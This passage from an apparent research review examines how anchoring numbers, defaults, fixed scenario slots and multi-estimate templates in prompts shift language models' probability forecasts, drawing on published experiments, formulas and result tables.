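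Asking the model to think cautiously slightly raised the share of anchored questions, from 35% to 37% for Llama 3.1 8B and from 40% to 43% for Qwen2.5 7B. A longer procedure, in which the model first set a standard for its answer, lowered the share to 25% for Llama but didn't change it for Qwen. In *Anchoring Bias in Large Language Models* (2024), Lou and Sun had similarly found that neither step-by-step reasoning nor an instruction to ignore the hint reliably removed anchoring in GPT-3.5, GPT-4 and GPT-4o. Their work is now mostly of historical interest, because those models are several generations old and some of the hints were expert opinions, which deserve some weight.

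Jhang's Experiment A includes much newer models. It uses 50 factual questions, 30 of them from SynAnchors, and each prompt contains a number that is 1.5 times too high or too low. One version of the prompt attributes the number to an unrelated random-number generator and asks whether the true value is higher or lower. Another attributes the same number to a "reliable reference source".

Qwen3 8B, answering without reasoning, had an average index of 0.946 for the random numbers. Its answers after a high number were typically about 2.15 times its answers after a low one, close to the 2.25 that copying the numbers would give. The average for gpt-oss-120b was 0.039, which means its answers after high and low numbers typically differed by about 3%. GPT-6.1 Sol and Claude Sonnet 5.5 also had small averages, and the preregistered tests on Claude and gpt-oss-120b found no pull from random numbers.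 When Jhang asked for five weighted estimates instead of one answer, the index fell to 0.338 for Qwen3 8B but rose to 0.197 for gpt-oss-120b.

These questions have answers that a model can know, so the results don't show that strong models have outgrown anchoring. In a trial round, GPT-6.1 Sol and Gemini 3.8 Flash already knew so many of the answers that Jhang downgraded the tests planned for them to descriptive results. A model that knows how many fjords Norway has can ignore a random number, or a wrong number from a reliable source. Owusu, Wiegreffe and Feldman (2026) report in *Localizing Anchoring Pathways in Language Models* that earlier work by two of them found that models with low confidence remain susceptible to anchoring even when they are accurate, and that confident models can resist it even when they are wrong. Forecasting looks much more like the low-confidence case, because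 nobody knows in advance whether, for example, a bill will pass.

Jhang tested GPT-4o mini on four weighted-average problems whose answers were percentages. The model's answers were 3.3 points higher after an irrelevant high number than after an irrelevant low one. With only four problems, this suggests only that the effect may also occur when the answer is a percentage.

### Defaults and advice

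Jhang's Experiment E tests defaults. Each of 32 questions describes a person choosing between two everyday options and asks for the probability that one is better for that person. In some versions, the prompt marks one option as the current arrangement or the preselected default, and states that the assignment was random. In others, an independent adviser who has reviewed the person's circumstances recommends one option. The effect is an option's probability when it is marked or recommended, minus its probability when the other option is.

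None of the preregistered tests confirmed an effect of random defaults or status quo labels, and several of the average shifts were small. But advice moved the answer by more than 5 points in every configuration, so the models used this part of the prompt and responded differently to a recommendation than to a random default.

As Jhang points out, failing to confirm an effect doesn't show that there is none. With only 32 questions, a shift of a couple of points could easily go undetected. The experiment also differs from a real template in two ways. Its defaults were options, whereas the worrying case for forecasts is a number already in the probability field. The models were also told that the default was random, whereas a form with 50 in the box gives no explanation for the number, and a model might reasonably assume that somebody chose it for a reason.

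### Numbers that the prompt asserts

Models respond very differently when the prompt presents a number as fact. In *Prompt Framing Distorts Count-Based Evaluation of LLM Error Detection*, Yang (2026) gave six models 123 short passages, each with three to seven language errors. Yang's prompt asked the models to find the errors and gave an "exact" number of them that was either two too high or two too low.

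That difference of four errors in the prompt moved GPT-4o's count by 3.74 errors on average, GPT-5.4's by 3.29, Claude Haiku 4.5's by 3.61 and Claude Sonnet 4.6's by 3.54. In one passage, GPT-4o found a single real error when the prompt gave no number. When the prompt gave the number as six, it repeated that error and invented five more. The two Gemini models moved by only about 0.2 errors, but they also reported two or three errors too few regardless of the prompt, so they may just tend strongly to report few errors.

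Yang does not call this anchoring in the psychological sense, since the models may have been imitating the prompt or treating the number as an instruction. The distinction makes little difference to someone reading the output. In a test on 83 passages, stating the *correct* number in the prompt raised agreement on the count (an F1 score, which runs from 0 to 1) by 0.22 on average, but raised a comparable score for finding the right errors by only 0.04. The models looked much better at the task because the prompt had supplied the correct count.

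The table puts these results side by side.

| How the prompt presents the number | Model | Anchoring index |
|---|---|---|
| Output of a random-number generator | gpt-oss-120b | 0.04 |
| Output of a random-number generator | Qwen3 8B | 0.95 |
| Spin of a wheel | Median of six small models | 0.13 |
| "Is it higher or lower than this?" | DeepSeek-R1 | 0.28 |
| "Is it higher or lower than this?" | GPT-4o | 0.34 |
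| Stated as fact | Gemini 3.1 Pro | 0.04 |
| Stated as fact | GPT-5.4 | 0.82 |
| Stated as fact | GPT-4o | 0.94 |

The comparison is rough, because the tasks differ and the two rows for the random-number generator use logarithms. Still, GPT-4o's values differ greatly between the two headings it appears under, and it was also fairly good at ignoring slot machines. How the prompt presents a number seems to matter at least as much as how strong the model is. Writing "our team currently puts this at 30%" in a forecasting prompt is probably a bigger concern than leaving a stray figure in the background material.

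### Forecasts with a market price in view

The best evidence on the effect of an informative number in the prompt comes from Prophet Arena, a benchmark built from live questions on the prediction market Kalshi (Yang, Mahns and colleagues, 2025, *LLM-as-a-Prophet*). Every model received the same news items and the latest market prices before each forecast.

The prices clearly helped. On a sample of 100 events, the average Brier score across models was best with both news and prices, only slightly worse with prices alone, and worst with neither. On the full set of 1,367 events, GPT-5 scored 0.184, the market 0.187, Claude Sonnet 4 0.194 and Llama 4 Scout 0.219. The gap between GPT-5 and the market is within the margin of error. Llama 4 Scout could have matched the market by copying the price from its prompt, but it did worse because it moved away from that price.

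Yang and colleagues also plotted the models' probabilities against market prices. The forecasts mostly followed the price but were more conservative. When the price was near 0% or 100%, Llama 4 Scout rarely gave an equally extreme probability. GPT-5 and Grok 4 stayed closer to the price, and Claude Sonnet 4 occasionally went slightly above it when it was around 50% to 60%.

The plots cover only markets that resolved to Yes, so they cannot show whether the models moved probabilities towards 50% or lowered every probability, including those of events that never happened. Distinguishing the two would require markets that resolved to No. Yang and colleagues attribute the caution to the added news. This is plausible, but the plots compare the models with the market, not forecasts with and without news.

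These results also do not give an anchoring index, because the prices were real, and a high price and a high forecast may both reflect the same evidence. Measuring the pull would require showing the same model the same question with the price altered, say to 50% and to 70%, and comparing the change in its forecast against how reliable such prices have been.

### How a number gets into the answer

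Part of the explanation comes from work on few-shot prompts, which show a model several solved examples before the real question. In *Calibrate Before Use*, Zhao, Wallace and colleagues (2021) found that GPT-3 favored answers that were common among the examples or appeared near the end of the prompt. Lin and colleagues also noticed the preference for answers near the end.

Zhao and colleagues measured this bias by replacing the real question with a content-free input such as "N/A". If the prompt contains film reviews labelled positive or negative, the model should give both labels equal probability for "N/A". If it gives "positive" 70% instead, that figure comes from the examples and the model's existing tendencies, since there is no review. To correct a later answer, they divide each label's probability by its probability for "N/A". A review that gets 60% positive and 40% negative then scores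 0.6/0.7 = 0.86 for positive and 0.4/0.3 = 1.33 for negative, so the corrected answer is "negative".

One could run a forecasting template on an empty question in the same way and check whether the model returns the example value. This would be an easy way to detect a possible problem but a poor way to correct it, because it is unclear what probability a model should give when the question names no event. With two labels, an even split is the obvious neutral answer.

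More recently, Huang and colleagues traced ten anchored questions through Llama 3.1 8B by corrupting the prompt, then restoring the internal activations one place at a time to see which brought back the original answer. For the comparison questions, the anchor and the words "higher" and "lower" mattered only in the layers before the middle of the network, and the model's own reply of "higher" or "lower" hardly mattered. This counts against the idea that models anchor mainly because they keep their answers consistent with their first reply.

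Owusu and colleagues studied the effect in more detail, using the base and instruction-tuned versions of Qwen2.5 and Llama 3.1 with 7 or 8 billion parameters. They turned 100 estimation questions into multiple-choice questions with nine options, and put a sentence about a slot machine that included a number before each one. The control prompt replaced the digits with Xs, which separates the number's effect from that of the rest of the sentence. SynAnchors lacks this control. In the instruction-tuned Qwen model, a low number moved the average choice down by 14% of the range of options, and a high number moved it up by 20%. In the instruction-tuned Llama model, the shifts were 6% and 2%.

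They then looked for the parts of the network that carry the effect. They kept the activations of a few parts from the control run, replaced all the others with those from the run with the number, and measured how much of the model's original preference for the correct option over the anchor remained. On a score from 0 to 1 that rewards recovering this preference with few parts, their best method for choosing connections between components scored between 0.92 and 0.97, while choosing whole components scored at most 0.71. So there seems to be no single "anchoring unit" to switch off. Within each model, the effect relied on nearly the same layers for high and low numbers, and these layers were earlier in Llama than in Qwen. Instruction tuning left the layers much the same but changed which connections mattered most.

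These results describe only small models and one part of the effect. The metric compares the correct option with the option equal to the anchor, so it mainly measures a tendency to choose the anchor. Its correlation with the overall shift in answers ranged from 0.18 to 0.75.

An average index of 0.2 could mean that every answer moves a fifth of the way to the anchor, or that one answer in five copies it exactly. The difference matters because a correction can undo a uniform drift, but a copied answer contains no information about the event. In Yang's experiment, the GPT and Claude models repeated the inflated count exactly in 93% to 100% of cases, which is copying or obedience rather than drift.

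### Example values in forecasting templates

Some forecasting systems include example probabilities in their prompts. In *ALPHABET*, Ye, Zhang and colleagues (2026) trained the open model GLM-4.5-Air to search for news and forecast events. Their format instructions show an answer of 0.63 for yes and 0.37 for no, and a football example with 0.33, 0.17 and 0.50. The prompt labels these numbers as illustrative. In the version where the model keeps a notebook, a longer example gives yes a probability of 0.32.

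These particular examples may do little harm. The notebook example and the answer example point in opposite directions, and the model can't copy both because the prompt requires its notebook and its answer to agree. Training also rewards a good Brier score, so regularly drifting towards 0.63 would reduce the model's reward, and it may learn to ignore the example. For a model without this training, the only warning is the word "illustrative". That may not protect it much, since warnings did little good in the anchoring experiments, at least with older and smaller models.

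Ye and colleagues' comparisons can't show whether the example numbers in the prompt pull answers towards them. For instance, to find out whether training had improved the search for evidence or the use of it, they gave models different evidence but the same instructions, including the example numbers. Any pull from those numbers would be present in every condition.

Suppose the evidence supports a forecast of 10%, the format instruction contains the example 0.63, and the model moves a fraction *w* of the way towards it. The forecast shifts by *w* × 0.53, which worsens the expected Brier score by the square of that shift. If *w* is 0.04, gpt-oss-120b's index for random numbers, the forecast rises to about 12% and the score worsens by 0.0004. If *w* is 0.34, GPT-4o's index for comparison questions, the forecast rises to 28% and the score worsens by 0.03, far more than the differences between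 leading models. Neither value of *w* comes from an example in a format instruction, so the true increase could be anywhere in this range or outside it.

Yang and colleagues varied the prompt in Prophet Arena and report that calibration stayed stable for most models. This is only mildly reassuring, because calibration is an average over many forecasts, and individual forecasts can move in opposite directions without changing it.

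None of these experiments varied the example value in a probability template, but a direct test would be simple. Researchers could take a few hundred questions whose outcomes are known but which the model can't have seen in training. They would ask each question several times with each of four templates, identical except for the example, which is 0.10, 0.50, 0.90 or absent. The template without an example can use a placeholder, as Jhang's does by asking for "Probability: NN%" and explaining that NN is a number from 0 to 100.

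The anchoring index is the average answer with 0.90 in the template minus the average answer with 0.10, divided by 0.80. The 0.50 template would show whether an example in the middle of the range pulls high forecasts down and low ones up. Counting answers that exactly match the example would help distinguish copying from a smaller shift towards it. This would be easier with unusual values such as 0.11 and 0.89, because models often write round numbers even without an example to copy.

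A few hundred questions would be enough to detect even a small pull. If the difference between the 0.10 and 0.90 templates varies across questions with a standard deviation of 10 percentage points, the average difference can be estimated to within about 1.1 points, or 0.014 on the index, with 300 questions. Detecting the harm to accuracy would take far more questions, because an index of 0.05 adds at most 0.002 to the expected Brier score.

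Until someone runs the test, the placeholder is the safer choice, and it seems to have almost no drawback. In Jhang's main experiments, most of which used templates with placeholders, all but 21 of 22,212 requests produced a usable answer with at most one retry.

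## Do fixed scenario and outcome slots flatten a forecast?

If a template lists five scenarios with a blank beside each, a model may start from an equal split of 20% each and adjust too little. This would flatten the forecast, giving too little probability to the likely scenarios and too much to the unlikely ones. Ye and colleagues warn the model against uniform splits in their forecasting prompt.

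Lists of this length are common in scenario planning, where analysts describe a few contrasting futures and work out what each would mean. Guides often recommend at most three to five scenarios, as Wheatcroft, Wynn and colleagues note in *The Scenario Culture* (2019). The scenarios should be plausible and distinct, but they need not be equally likely.

### How people divide probability

People tend to judge an event more likely when the question spells out its parts. For example, they give a higher probability to death by homicide "from an acquaintance or from a stranger" than to death by homicide, according to a review by Busemeyer, Franco and Pothos (2018), *Quantum Probability Explanations for Probability Judgment 'Errors'*. Tversky and Koehler's *Support Theory* (1994) explains this by assuming that people judge descriptions of events, not the events themselves. Each description has some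 support, s, which is roughly the strength of the evidence that it brings to mind. The judged probability of A against an alternative B is

s(A) ÷ (s(A) + s(B)).

If "homicide" has a support of 10 and "any other cause" has 90, homicide gets a probability of 10%. If mentioning acquaintances and strangers brings more cases to mind and raises homicide's support to 13, its probability rises to 13/103, or 12.6%. Judgments of two complementary outcomes add up to 100% because they share a denominator. With three or more outcomes, people compare each one with a vague "anything else" that has too little support, so the separate judgments add up to more than 100%. Tversky and Koehler's experiments confirmed both patterns. But Busemeyer and colleagues note that spelling out the parts can also lower a probability, when the question names one unlikely part and lumps the rest together.

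Partition dependence is closer to what a scenario template might cause. Fox and Rottenstreich demonstrated it in 2003 by describing one event in two ways. Someone who knows nothing about the weather might answer 1/2 when asked whether Sunday will be hotter than every other day next week, because the question suggests two possibilities, yes and no. The same person might answer 1/7 when asked whether the hottest day of the week will be Sunday, because that wording suggests seven possibilities, one for each day. The table shows some of Fox and Rottenstreich's results, as Ding and Feldman summarize them in *Revisiting Partition Priming in judgment under uncertainty*.

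| Measure | Yes-or-no wording | Which-one wording |
|---|---|---|
| Share answering exactly 1/n, with little or no relevant knowledge | 19% | 49% |
| Median chance that a job candidate succeeds, after reading part of a recommendation letter | 40% | 23% |
| Share choosing the riskier of two bets | 23% | 11% |

Fox and Rottenstreich tested whether the which-one wording simply makes people give lower numbers. They asked about an event that covered more than half of the listed possibilities, so an equal split would put its probability above 1/2. The which-one wording raised the average answer from 61% to 72%, although the medians were almost the same.

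These studies were small, with 20 to 74 people per wording. Ding and Feldman repeated most of them with 603 Americans and mostly confirmed the effect, but it was weaker. They found no consistent support for the result on bets or for the result on one of the three questions that people answered without relevant knowledge.

In *Subjective probability assessment in decision analysis* (2005), Fox and Clemen report five studies in which a question listed possible events, as a template does, and people's probabilities drifted towards an equal split over them. They suggest that people start from equal shares and then adjust too little for what they know. The bias shrank as people knew more about the subject, but even leading experts in decision analysis showed it. Fox and Clemen argue that the effect can't be fully explained by people assuming that whoever wrote the list thought each entry worth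 including, by vague categories, or by the way a list brings its entries to mind. *Partition priming in judgments of imprecise probabilities* reports the same dependence on the listed events when people give a lower and an upper probability instead of a single number.

### How to measure the pull

A simple formula captures the idea of starting from equal shares and adjusting too little:

q = w/n + (1 − w)p.

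Here p is the probability the forecaster would report without the pull, n is the number of slots, w is the strength of the pull, and q is the reported probability. Clemen and Ulu start from a similar linear model in *Interior Additivity and Subjective Probability Assessment of Continuous Variables* to look for ways to reduce partition dependence. With w = 0.2, an arbitrary value chosen for illustration, the formula gives these results.

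| Without the pull | Two slots | Three slots | Five slots |
|---|---|---|---|
| 70% | 66% | 62.7% | 60% |
| 20% | 26% | 22.7% | 20% |
| 2% | 11.6% | 8.3% | 5.6% |

Probabilities move toward 1/n, where n is the number of slots. Adding slots therefore increases the error for the 70% event but reduces it for the 2% event. The reported probabilities still add up to 100%, so checking the total won't reveal the problem.

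Splitting a scenario in two would reveal it. If an event occupies m of the n slots, its total becomes wm/n + (1 − w)p, which rises with the number of slots it gets. The difficulty is that a new slot can also carry information, like the larger cut in the European Central Bank example. A fairer test would use two lists that mention the same facts:

- a cut and the euro rises that day; a cut and it does not; no cut
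- a cut; no cut and the euro rises that day; no cut and it does not

A cut takes up two of the three slots in one list and one of three in the other. If the evidence supports a 30% chance of a cut and w is 0.2, the model would report a total of 37.3% for a cut with the first list and 30.7% with the second. Dividing the 6.7-point difference by the difference in slot shares, 1/3, recovers w = 0.2. A model without partition dependence would report the same total with both lists.

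An "other" slot allows a second test. If the named outcomes already cover everything, as "cut, no change, increase" does, "other" should get nothing, and any probability it does get is w/n. A strong model would probably recognize this and report 0%. Deleting some named scenarios, so that "other" has to absorb them, would be more revealing. Suppose the evidence supports 40%, 20%, 15% and 15% for four scenarios and 10% for "other". Deleting the two 15% scenarios should raise "other" to 40%. With w = 0.2, the model would report a total of 44% for those two scenarios and "other" before the deletion, but only 38.7% for the enlarged "other" afterward. Fox and Clemen connect partition dependence with older research on this effect, which psychologists call pruning bias.

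### What experiments on language models show

The claim that slots flatten forecasts rests on human data. There seems to be no published experiment that varies only the number of slots in a question put to a language model. The value of w is therefore unknown for every model, and it may be zero.

Fixed slots could flatten a model's forecast. Models learn from text written by people, who may spread probability too evenly across the options they are given, and a model that knows little about a question needs a starting point, which could be an equal probability for each slot. But a strong model may recognize that two slots describe the same event, and it may know enough about the subject to need no starting point. Existing experiments test only related questions.

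Zhu and Griffiths (2024), in *Incoherent Probability Judgments in Large Language Models*, asked GPT-4, GPT-3.5 and two Llama 2 models about 24 pairs of events, such as rainy and cold weather in England. They requested each probability separately and then checked whether the answers were consistent. For example, the chance of A plus the chance of "B but not A" should equal the chance of "A or B". The models broke such rules in the same pattern as people do, and their probabilities for the parts tended to add up to more than their probability for the whole. Larger models were less inconsistent. All four models are now several generations old.

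This may look like partition dependence, but the explanation could be different. In *Surprisingly Rational* (2012), Costello and Watts show that random noise can produce the human pattern. Suppose that people estimate a probability by recalling cases, and misread each case with probability d. Their average answer is then

(1 − d)p + d(1 − p) = d + (1 − 2d)p,

which is pulled towards 1/2, however many outcomes there are. For n outcomes that people judge separately, the answers add up to 1 + (n − 2)d on average. With d = 0.1, two complementary outcomes total 100% and five outcomes total 130%. Zhu and Griffiths prefer a different explanation, in which a model combines a limited sample with a prior centred on 1/2, but it leads to an equation of the same form. Neither explanation involves the number of slots.

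Newer models also appear consistent when there are two outcomes. When Petridis and colleagues had models assign numbers to opposite expressions such as "likely" and "unlikely", the pairs added up to nearly 100, closer to 100 than people's pairs do. Support theory and the noise account both predict this for two outcomes, so we can't infer from it what happens with five.

Slots can also skew probabilities instead of flattening them. *Implicit Probabilistic Reasoning Does Not Reflect Explicit Answers in Large Language Models* (2024) presented outcomes with labels such as "A" and "B" and described them as equally likely. Mistral Large gave "A" a token probability of 0.81 with two outcomes, 0.45 with four and 0.41 with six, when equal shares would be 0.50, 0.25 and 0.17. A model can show this kind of bias toward certain labels or positions in its token probabilities and still answer correctly,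 when asked directly, that the outcomes are equally likely. Any test of slots should therefore shuffle their order.

#### Asking about outcomes together or separately

Jhang's Experiment D shows that newer models also respond to how related questions are grouped. One item describes Tomasz, who hikes near his home every weekend and keeps a notebook of the birds he has seen. The models judged how likely he was to drive a truck for a living, and how likely he was to drive a truck *and* belong to a birdwatching club. The second can't be more likely than the first.

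Jhang asked for the probabilities either in separate calls or in a single reply. Across 20 such items, separate calls raised the probability of the combined statement relative to that of the single one by 2.5 points for GPT-6.1 Sol, 2.3 for Claude Sonnet 5.5, and 3.4 and 3.3 for Gemini 3.8 Flash at low and high reasoning effort. Claude and Gemini at high effort still gave the combined statement the lower probability on average, so the increase doesn't mean that separate calls made the models illogical. Jhang can't say why a single reply helps, because it both makes the logical rule visible and gives the model access to the numbers it has already written.

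Unrelated items in the same batch also affect verdicts, at least for smaller models. In *Judged in Company*, Xie and Alanwar (2026) had models grade 2,000 items per task in batches of 25, with a slot in the reply for each verdict. Assigning the same items to new random batches changed 11% to 22% of decisions about harmful comments and students' short answers for five models with 4 to 9 billion parameters, and 6% to 15% for four models with 14 to 32 billion. On star ratings for reviews, a much easier task, it changed only 2.9% to 3.9% of the five smaller models' decisions.

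Most of the effect came from the items' order and positions, not from which items shared the batch. Reordering the other items changed only 4.0% of decisions in the first slot, compared with about 10% to 12% in later slots. This makes sense, because there are no earlier verdicts to influence the first one. When Xie and Alanwar replaced the earlier verdicts with those from another batch, 7% to 23% of decisions changed.

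These figures exaggerate how far the underlying judgments moved, because decisions flip easily when an item is close to the threshold. Under Xie and Alanwar's statistical model, a change of context that accounts for 1% of the variation in scores can flip 4.5% of decisions. AUROC hardly changed when the models graded items in batches instead of one by one. The warning about order still applies to forecasts, but the experiment used verdicts, not probabilities, and its items were independent. The scenarios in a forecast compete for the same 100%, so each one should depend on the others.

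#### When slots help

Listing alternatives can make a model's stated confidence more accurate. Wang, Ma and Liu (2025), in *Let the Model Distribute Its Doubt*, asked models either for one answer with a confidence or for all possible answers with probabilities that add up to 1. Asking for the full list lowered GPT-4.1's Brier score from 0.263 to 0.163 on multiple-choice questions and from 0.288 to 0.210 on open-ended questions.

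Some of this gain may come from flattening. The models were badly overconfident when they gave a single answer, so almost any shift towards the middle would have helped. But a uniform shift leaves the ranking of the answers unchanged, and GPT-4.1's AUROC on multiple-choice questions rose from 0.648 to 0.760. The list must therefore have helped the model distinguish its doubtful answers from its more reliable ones. The answers to all of these questions were already known, so the benefit may be smaller for forecasts.

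The nearest evidence from forecasting is Wen and Gui's *WorldFork*, in which a model creates its own scenarios by developing an event into branching timelines. The system records how much probability each path carries and how much remains unresolved, so a reader can see where the final number comes from. On 24 past events, masked to limit what the model could recall, branching lowered the Brier score from 0.282 to 0.214. Averaging this forecast equally with a direct one lowered the score to 0.205.

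The version without branches scored worse than the 0.25 it would have got by answering 50% to everything. Spreading probability over several timelines tends to make forecasts less extreme, which would help a forecaster this poor even if the timelines contained no insight. The improvement may also be due to chance, since branching did better on only 17 of the 24 events (p = 0.064) and the interval for the average gain includes zero. Wen and Gui call the results pilot evidence, and note in *From Forecast Scores to Auditable Benchmarks* that they explored multiple comparisons.

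### When should probabilities add up to 100%?

Probabilities for outcomes that exclude each other and cover every possibility must total 100%. A template can require this, or the user can rescale the probabilities afterwards by dividing each one by their total. Whether rescaling improves the probabilities depends on what was wrong with them, as four invented cases show.

| Problem | Best estimates | Stated | Rescaled | Total error, before and after |
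|---|---|---|---|---|
| Every number is a fifth too high | 60, 30, 10 | 72, 36, 12 | 60, 30, 10 | 20 → 0 |
| One number is too high | 60, 30, 10 | 60, 30, 30 | 50, 25, 25 | 20 → 30 |
| Noise pulls each number towards 50 | 60, 30, 10 | 58, 34, 18 | 52.7, 30.9, 16.4 | 14 → 14.6 |
| The list omits an outcome with a 20% chance | 48, 24, 8 | 48, 24, 8 | 60, 30, 10 | 0 → 20 |

Rescaling probabilities to sum to 1 removes an error that inflates them all by the same factor. If only one probability is wrong, rescaling shrinks that error but spreads part of it to the others. The most worrying case for scenario templates is when they omit a possible outcome, because rescaling then makes correct probabilities too high. Wheatcroft and colleagues warn that scenarios often fail to cover everything that could happen, and that their probabilities are then ill-defined.

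An "other" slot solves this in principle, and it helped in Wang and colleagues' experiments. Removing "None of the above" from their prompt for open-ended questions worsened the Brier score from 0.210 to 0.226 for GPT-4.1 and from 0.333 to 0.476 for the much smaller Qwen3-4B. But models may not use such a slot well. *None of the Above, Less of the Right* (2025) found that in most subjects GPT-4o mini was less confident in its choice, measured by token probability, when "none of the above" was the correct answer.

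It is less clear whether to require in the prompt that the probabilities total 100% or to rescale them afterward. Wang and colleagues compared Brier scores for both methods and for uncorrected answers.

| Model and questions | Prompt demands the total | No demand | No demand, rescaled |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1, multiple-choice | 0.163 | 0.236 | 0.159 |
| GPT-4.1, open-ended | 0.210 | 0.233 | 0.223 |
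| Qwen3-4B, multiple-choice | 0.247 | 0.393 | 0.199 |
| Qwen3-4B, open-ended | 0.333 | 0.421 | 0.306 |

Either method was better than doing nothing, but rescaling lowered AUROC on open-ended questions, from 0.733 to 0.674 for GPT-4.1 and from 0.693 to 0.636 for Qwen3-4B. This may be because the models chose how many answers to list. The total then depends partly on the length of the list, and dividing by that total adds noise when comparing questions.

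Jhang's suite P2-B avoids that problem by fixing the list at three outcomes that cover every possibility. Four models answered problems with known correct probabilities, and Jhang measured their errors in percentage points.

| How the models answered | Error as stated | Error after rescaling | Average total |
|---|---|---|---|
| In one reply, told to reach 100% | 9.05 | 8.67 | 102.6% |
| In one reply, no such instruction | 7.63 | 7.40 | 101.1% |
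| In three separate calls | 8.44 | 6.96 | 100.3% |

The instruction to make the probabilities total 100% seems to have made the forecasts slightly worse. Dropping it and rescaling afterwards lowered the error by 1.27 points, though the interval for that reduction runs from almost zero to 2.8 points. The models also picked the most likely outcome a little more often without the instruction, but that difference could be chance. The four models were small or ran without extended reasoning, and each probability was a weighted average of several candidates, so a plain request to a strong model might give a different result.

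Support theory and the noise account of human judgment both predict that separate answers for three outcomes will total more than 100%. If noise pulled each answer towards 1/2 with d = 0.1, the total would be 110%. The average total from separate calls was 100.3%, so these models showed almost no sign of the human pattern on these problems. Some individual totals must still have been above 100% and others below, because rescaling lowered the error by about 1.5 points. P2-B doesn't test partition dependence, since the number of outcomes was always three.

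Where the noise pattern occurs, rescaling can cause the same flattening that scenario templates are suspected of causing. Suppose a model estimates the probabilities of five outcomes separately, with d = 0.1. A 70% event gets 66% and a 2% event gets 11.6%, as with two slots in the mixture model. The five answers total 130%, so rescaling turns these two into 50.8% and 8.9%. The rescaled answers always follow the mixture formula exactly, with w = nd ÷ (1 + (n − 2)d), which is 0.38 here. Rescaling moves the rare event's estimate closer to the right value and the likely event's much further away. A study that records only rescaled answers could therefore find flattening in a model whose answers don't depend on the number of slots.

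Paleka and colleagues give an alternative to rescaling for an event and its complement, which is to convert both answers into odds for the event and take the geometric mean. Suppose a model gives an event 2% in one call and its complement 90% in another, which implies 10% for the event. Rescaling yields 2/92, or 2.2%, so the second answer barely affects the result. The geometric mean of the odds corresponds to a probability of 4.5%. The two methods hardly differ when both answers are near 50%, but the choice between them can double the reported probability of a rare risk.

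## Does asking for several weighted estimates help?

A template can also ask for several estimates of a statement's probability. In Jhang's version, the model gives five estimates and a weight for how likely each one is. The weights must sum to 1, and a program then computes the weighted average of the estimates.

Jhang prints GPT-6.1 Sol's reply when asked whether Tomasz, the hiker who keeps a notebook of birds, drives a truck for a living and belongs to a birdwatching club.

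| Estimate | Weight | Estimate × weight |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5% | 0.15 | 0.075% |
| 1% | 0.30 | 0.300% |
| 2% | 0.30 | 0.600% |
| 3% | 0.15 | 0.450% |
| 5% | 0.10 | 0.500% |
| Total | 1.00 | 1.925% |

In a separate call that requested a single number, the model answered 2%. The difference from the weighted average is negligible, and one example can't establish what usually happens. But the 5% estimate contributes a quarter of the average, though it has only a tenth of the weight. Estimates for a rare event can rise much further than they can fall, so one high value can dominate the average.

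If the weights reflect what the model believes, it should report the weighted mean of the estimates, because that minimizes its expected Brier score. For example, if a model gives a 30% chance to "the evidence supports 1%", a 30% chance to "the evidence supports 2%" and so on, its weights imply a probability of 1.925% for the event itself.

Averaging tends to produce fewer extreme answers regardless of the evidence, because the mean is 100% only if every candidate with any weight is 100%. For example, if a model would have answered 100% but instead lists 100, 95, 90, 80 and 70 with equal weights, the result is 87%.

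### Five candidates are not five opinions

Averaging usually helps when the errors are independent. If n estimates have the same error variance σ², and each pair of errors has correlation ρ, the variance of their plain average is

σ² × (1 + (n − 1)ρ) ÷ n.

If each estimate's error has variance σ², the equally weighted average of five estimates with independent errors has an error variance of σ²/5, so the typical error falls by 55%. If each pair of errors has a correlation of 0.8, the variance is 0.84σ², and the typical error falls by only 8%. Averaging doesn't reduce an error that all five estimates share, such as a general tendency to give high numbers.

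Vul and Pashler reported in 2008 that the mean of two estimates from one person was more accurate than a single estimate. In such studies, some time passes between the estimates, which makes them relatively independent. But a model writes all five candidates in one reply and computes the later ones from text that includes the earlier ones.

*Hearsay or Fact?* (Jhang, 2026) used the same template a month before the Tomasz study and asked some of the questions twice in separate calls, which gives a rough check on whether the template's estimates are independent. With single estimates, the two answers differed by an average of 9.6 points for Qwen3 8B, 7.7 for the small open model OLMo-2 7B and 2.3 for GPT-6.1 Sol. If the template supplied five independent estimates, equally weighted and each as noisy as a single estimate, these differences would fall to about 4.3, 3.4 and 1.0. With the template,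 they were 7.7, 9.5 and 2.0. Averaging clearly removed much less noise than it would have with five independent estimates, though the check covers only 20 items and a model may make each candidate noisier by spreading them out.

### The case for a list

The best-known early evidence comes from Tian and colleagues, who compared asking for one guess with asking for several. They drew on psychological research in which considering alternatives reduced people's overconfidence. Asking for four guesses instead of one lowered ECE for all five of their models on science questions and on TruthfulQA, where the models had been badly overconfident. GPT-4's ECE on science questions fell from 0.201 to 0.056. On trivia questions, where ECE was already below 0.08, it did not change consistently.

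Much of that gain came from correcting overconfidence, as the ChatGPT figures suggested. In nine of the fifteen combinations of model and dataset, four guesses still gave a better Brier score than a single guess after rescaling. In the other six they gave a worse one, including for GPT-4 on science questions, where the score was 0.185 with four guesses and 0.165 with one.

The method also differs from the five-estimate template because its guesses were rival answers, such as four possible names for a chemical, and the program kept the probability of the most likely one without averaging. This is closer to listing outcomes in slots than to listing five values of one probability.

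*Verbalized Sampling* (Zhang, Yu and colleagues, 2025) directly inspired Jhang's template. Its method has a model write several responses at once, each with a probability, because models tuned on human preferences tend to keep giving the most typical response. According to Jhang, the paper mainly measures how diverse the responses are. It also compares the stated probabilities with how often answers such as state names occur in a body of text. Matching those frequencies is a different task from estimating the chance that an event will happen, so the results don't show that asking for a list improves forecasts.

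Asking for several weighted estimates is still attractive for forecasts because models seem to avoid the middle of the scale, as they did when rating everyday inferences. Unlike a single number, a list also shows how spread out the candidate estimates are.

### Fewer extreme answers and smaller updates

*Hearsay or Fact?* measures how the five-estimate template affects such answers. Each item, taken from the δ-SNLI dataset, has a short description of a scene, a statement about it, and two extra sentences, one that makes the statement more likely and one that makes it less likely. In separate calls, the models estimated the statement's probability with neither extra sentence, with the first, and with the second.

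Jhang counts an answer as extreme if it is at most 5% or at least 95%. The response to evidence is half the gap between a model's answer after the extra supporting sentence and its answer after the opposing one, so answers of 90% and 40% give a response of 25 points. The table gives results for seven of the 15 configurations, each of which is a model with fixed settings.

| Model | Extreme answers, one estimate | Extreme answers, five estimates | Movement, one estimate | Movement, five estimates |
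|---|---|---|---|---|
| OLMo-2 7B | 42.0% | 4.9% | 20.0 | 6.3 |
| Qwen3 8B | 29.6% | 4.3% | 18.6 | 10.7 |
| gpt-oss-120b | 14.4% | 4.2% | 17.6 | 15.3 |
| GPT-6.1 Sol | 25.2% | 14.4% | 25.3 | 22.8 |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash, low effort | 38.8% | 22.5% | 26.6 | 24.1 |
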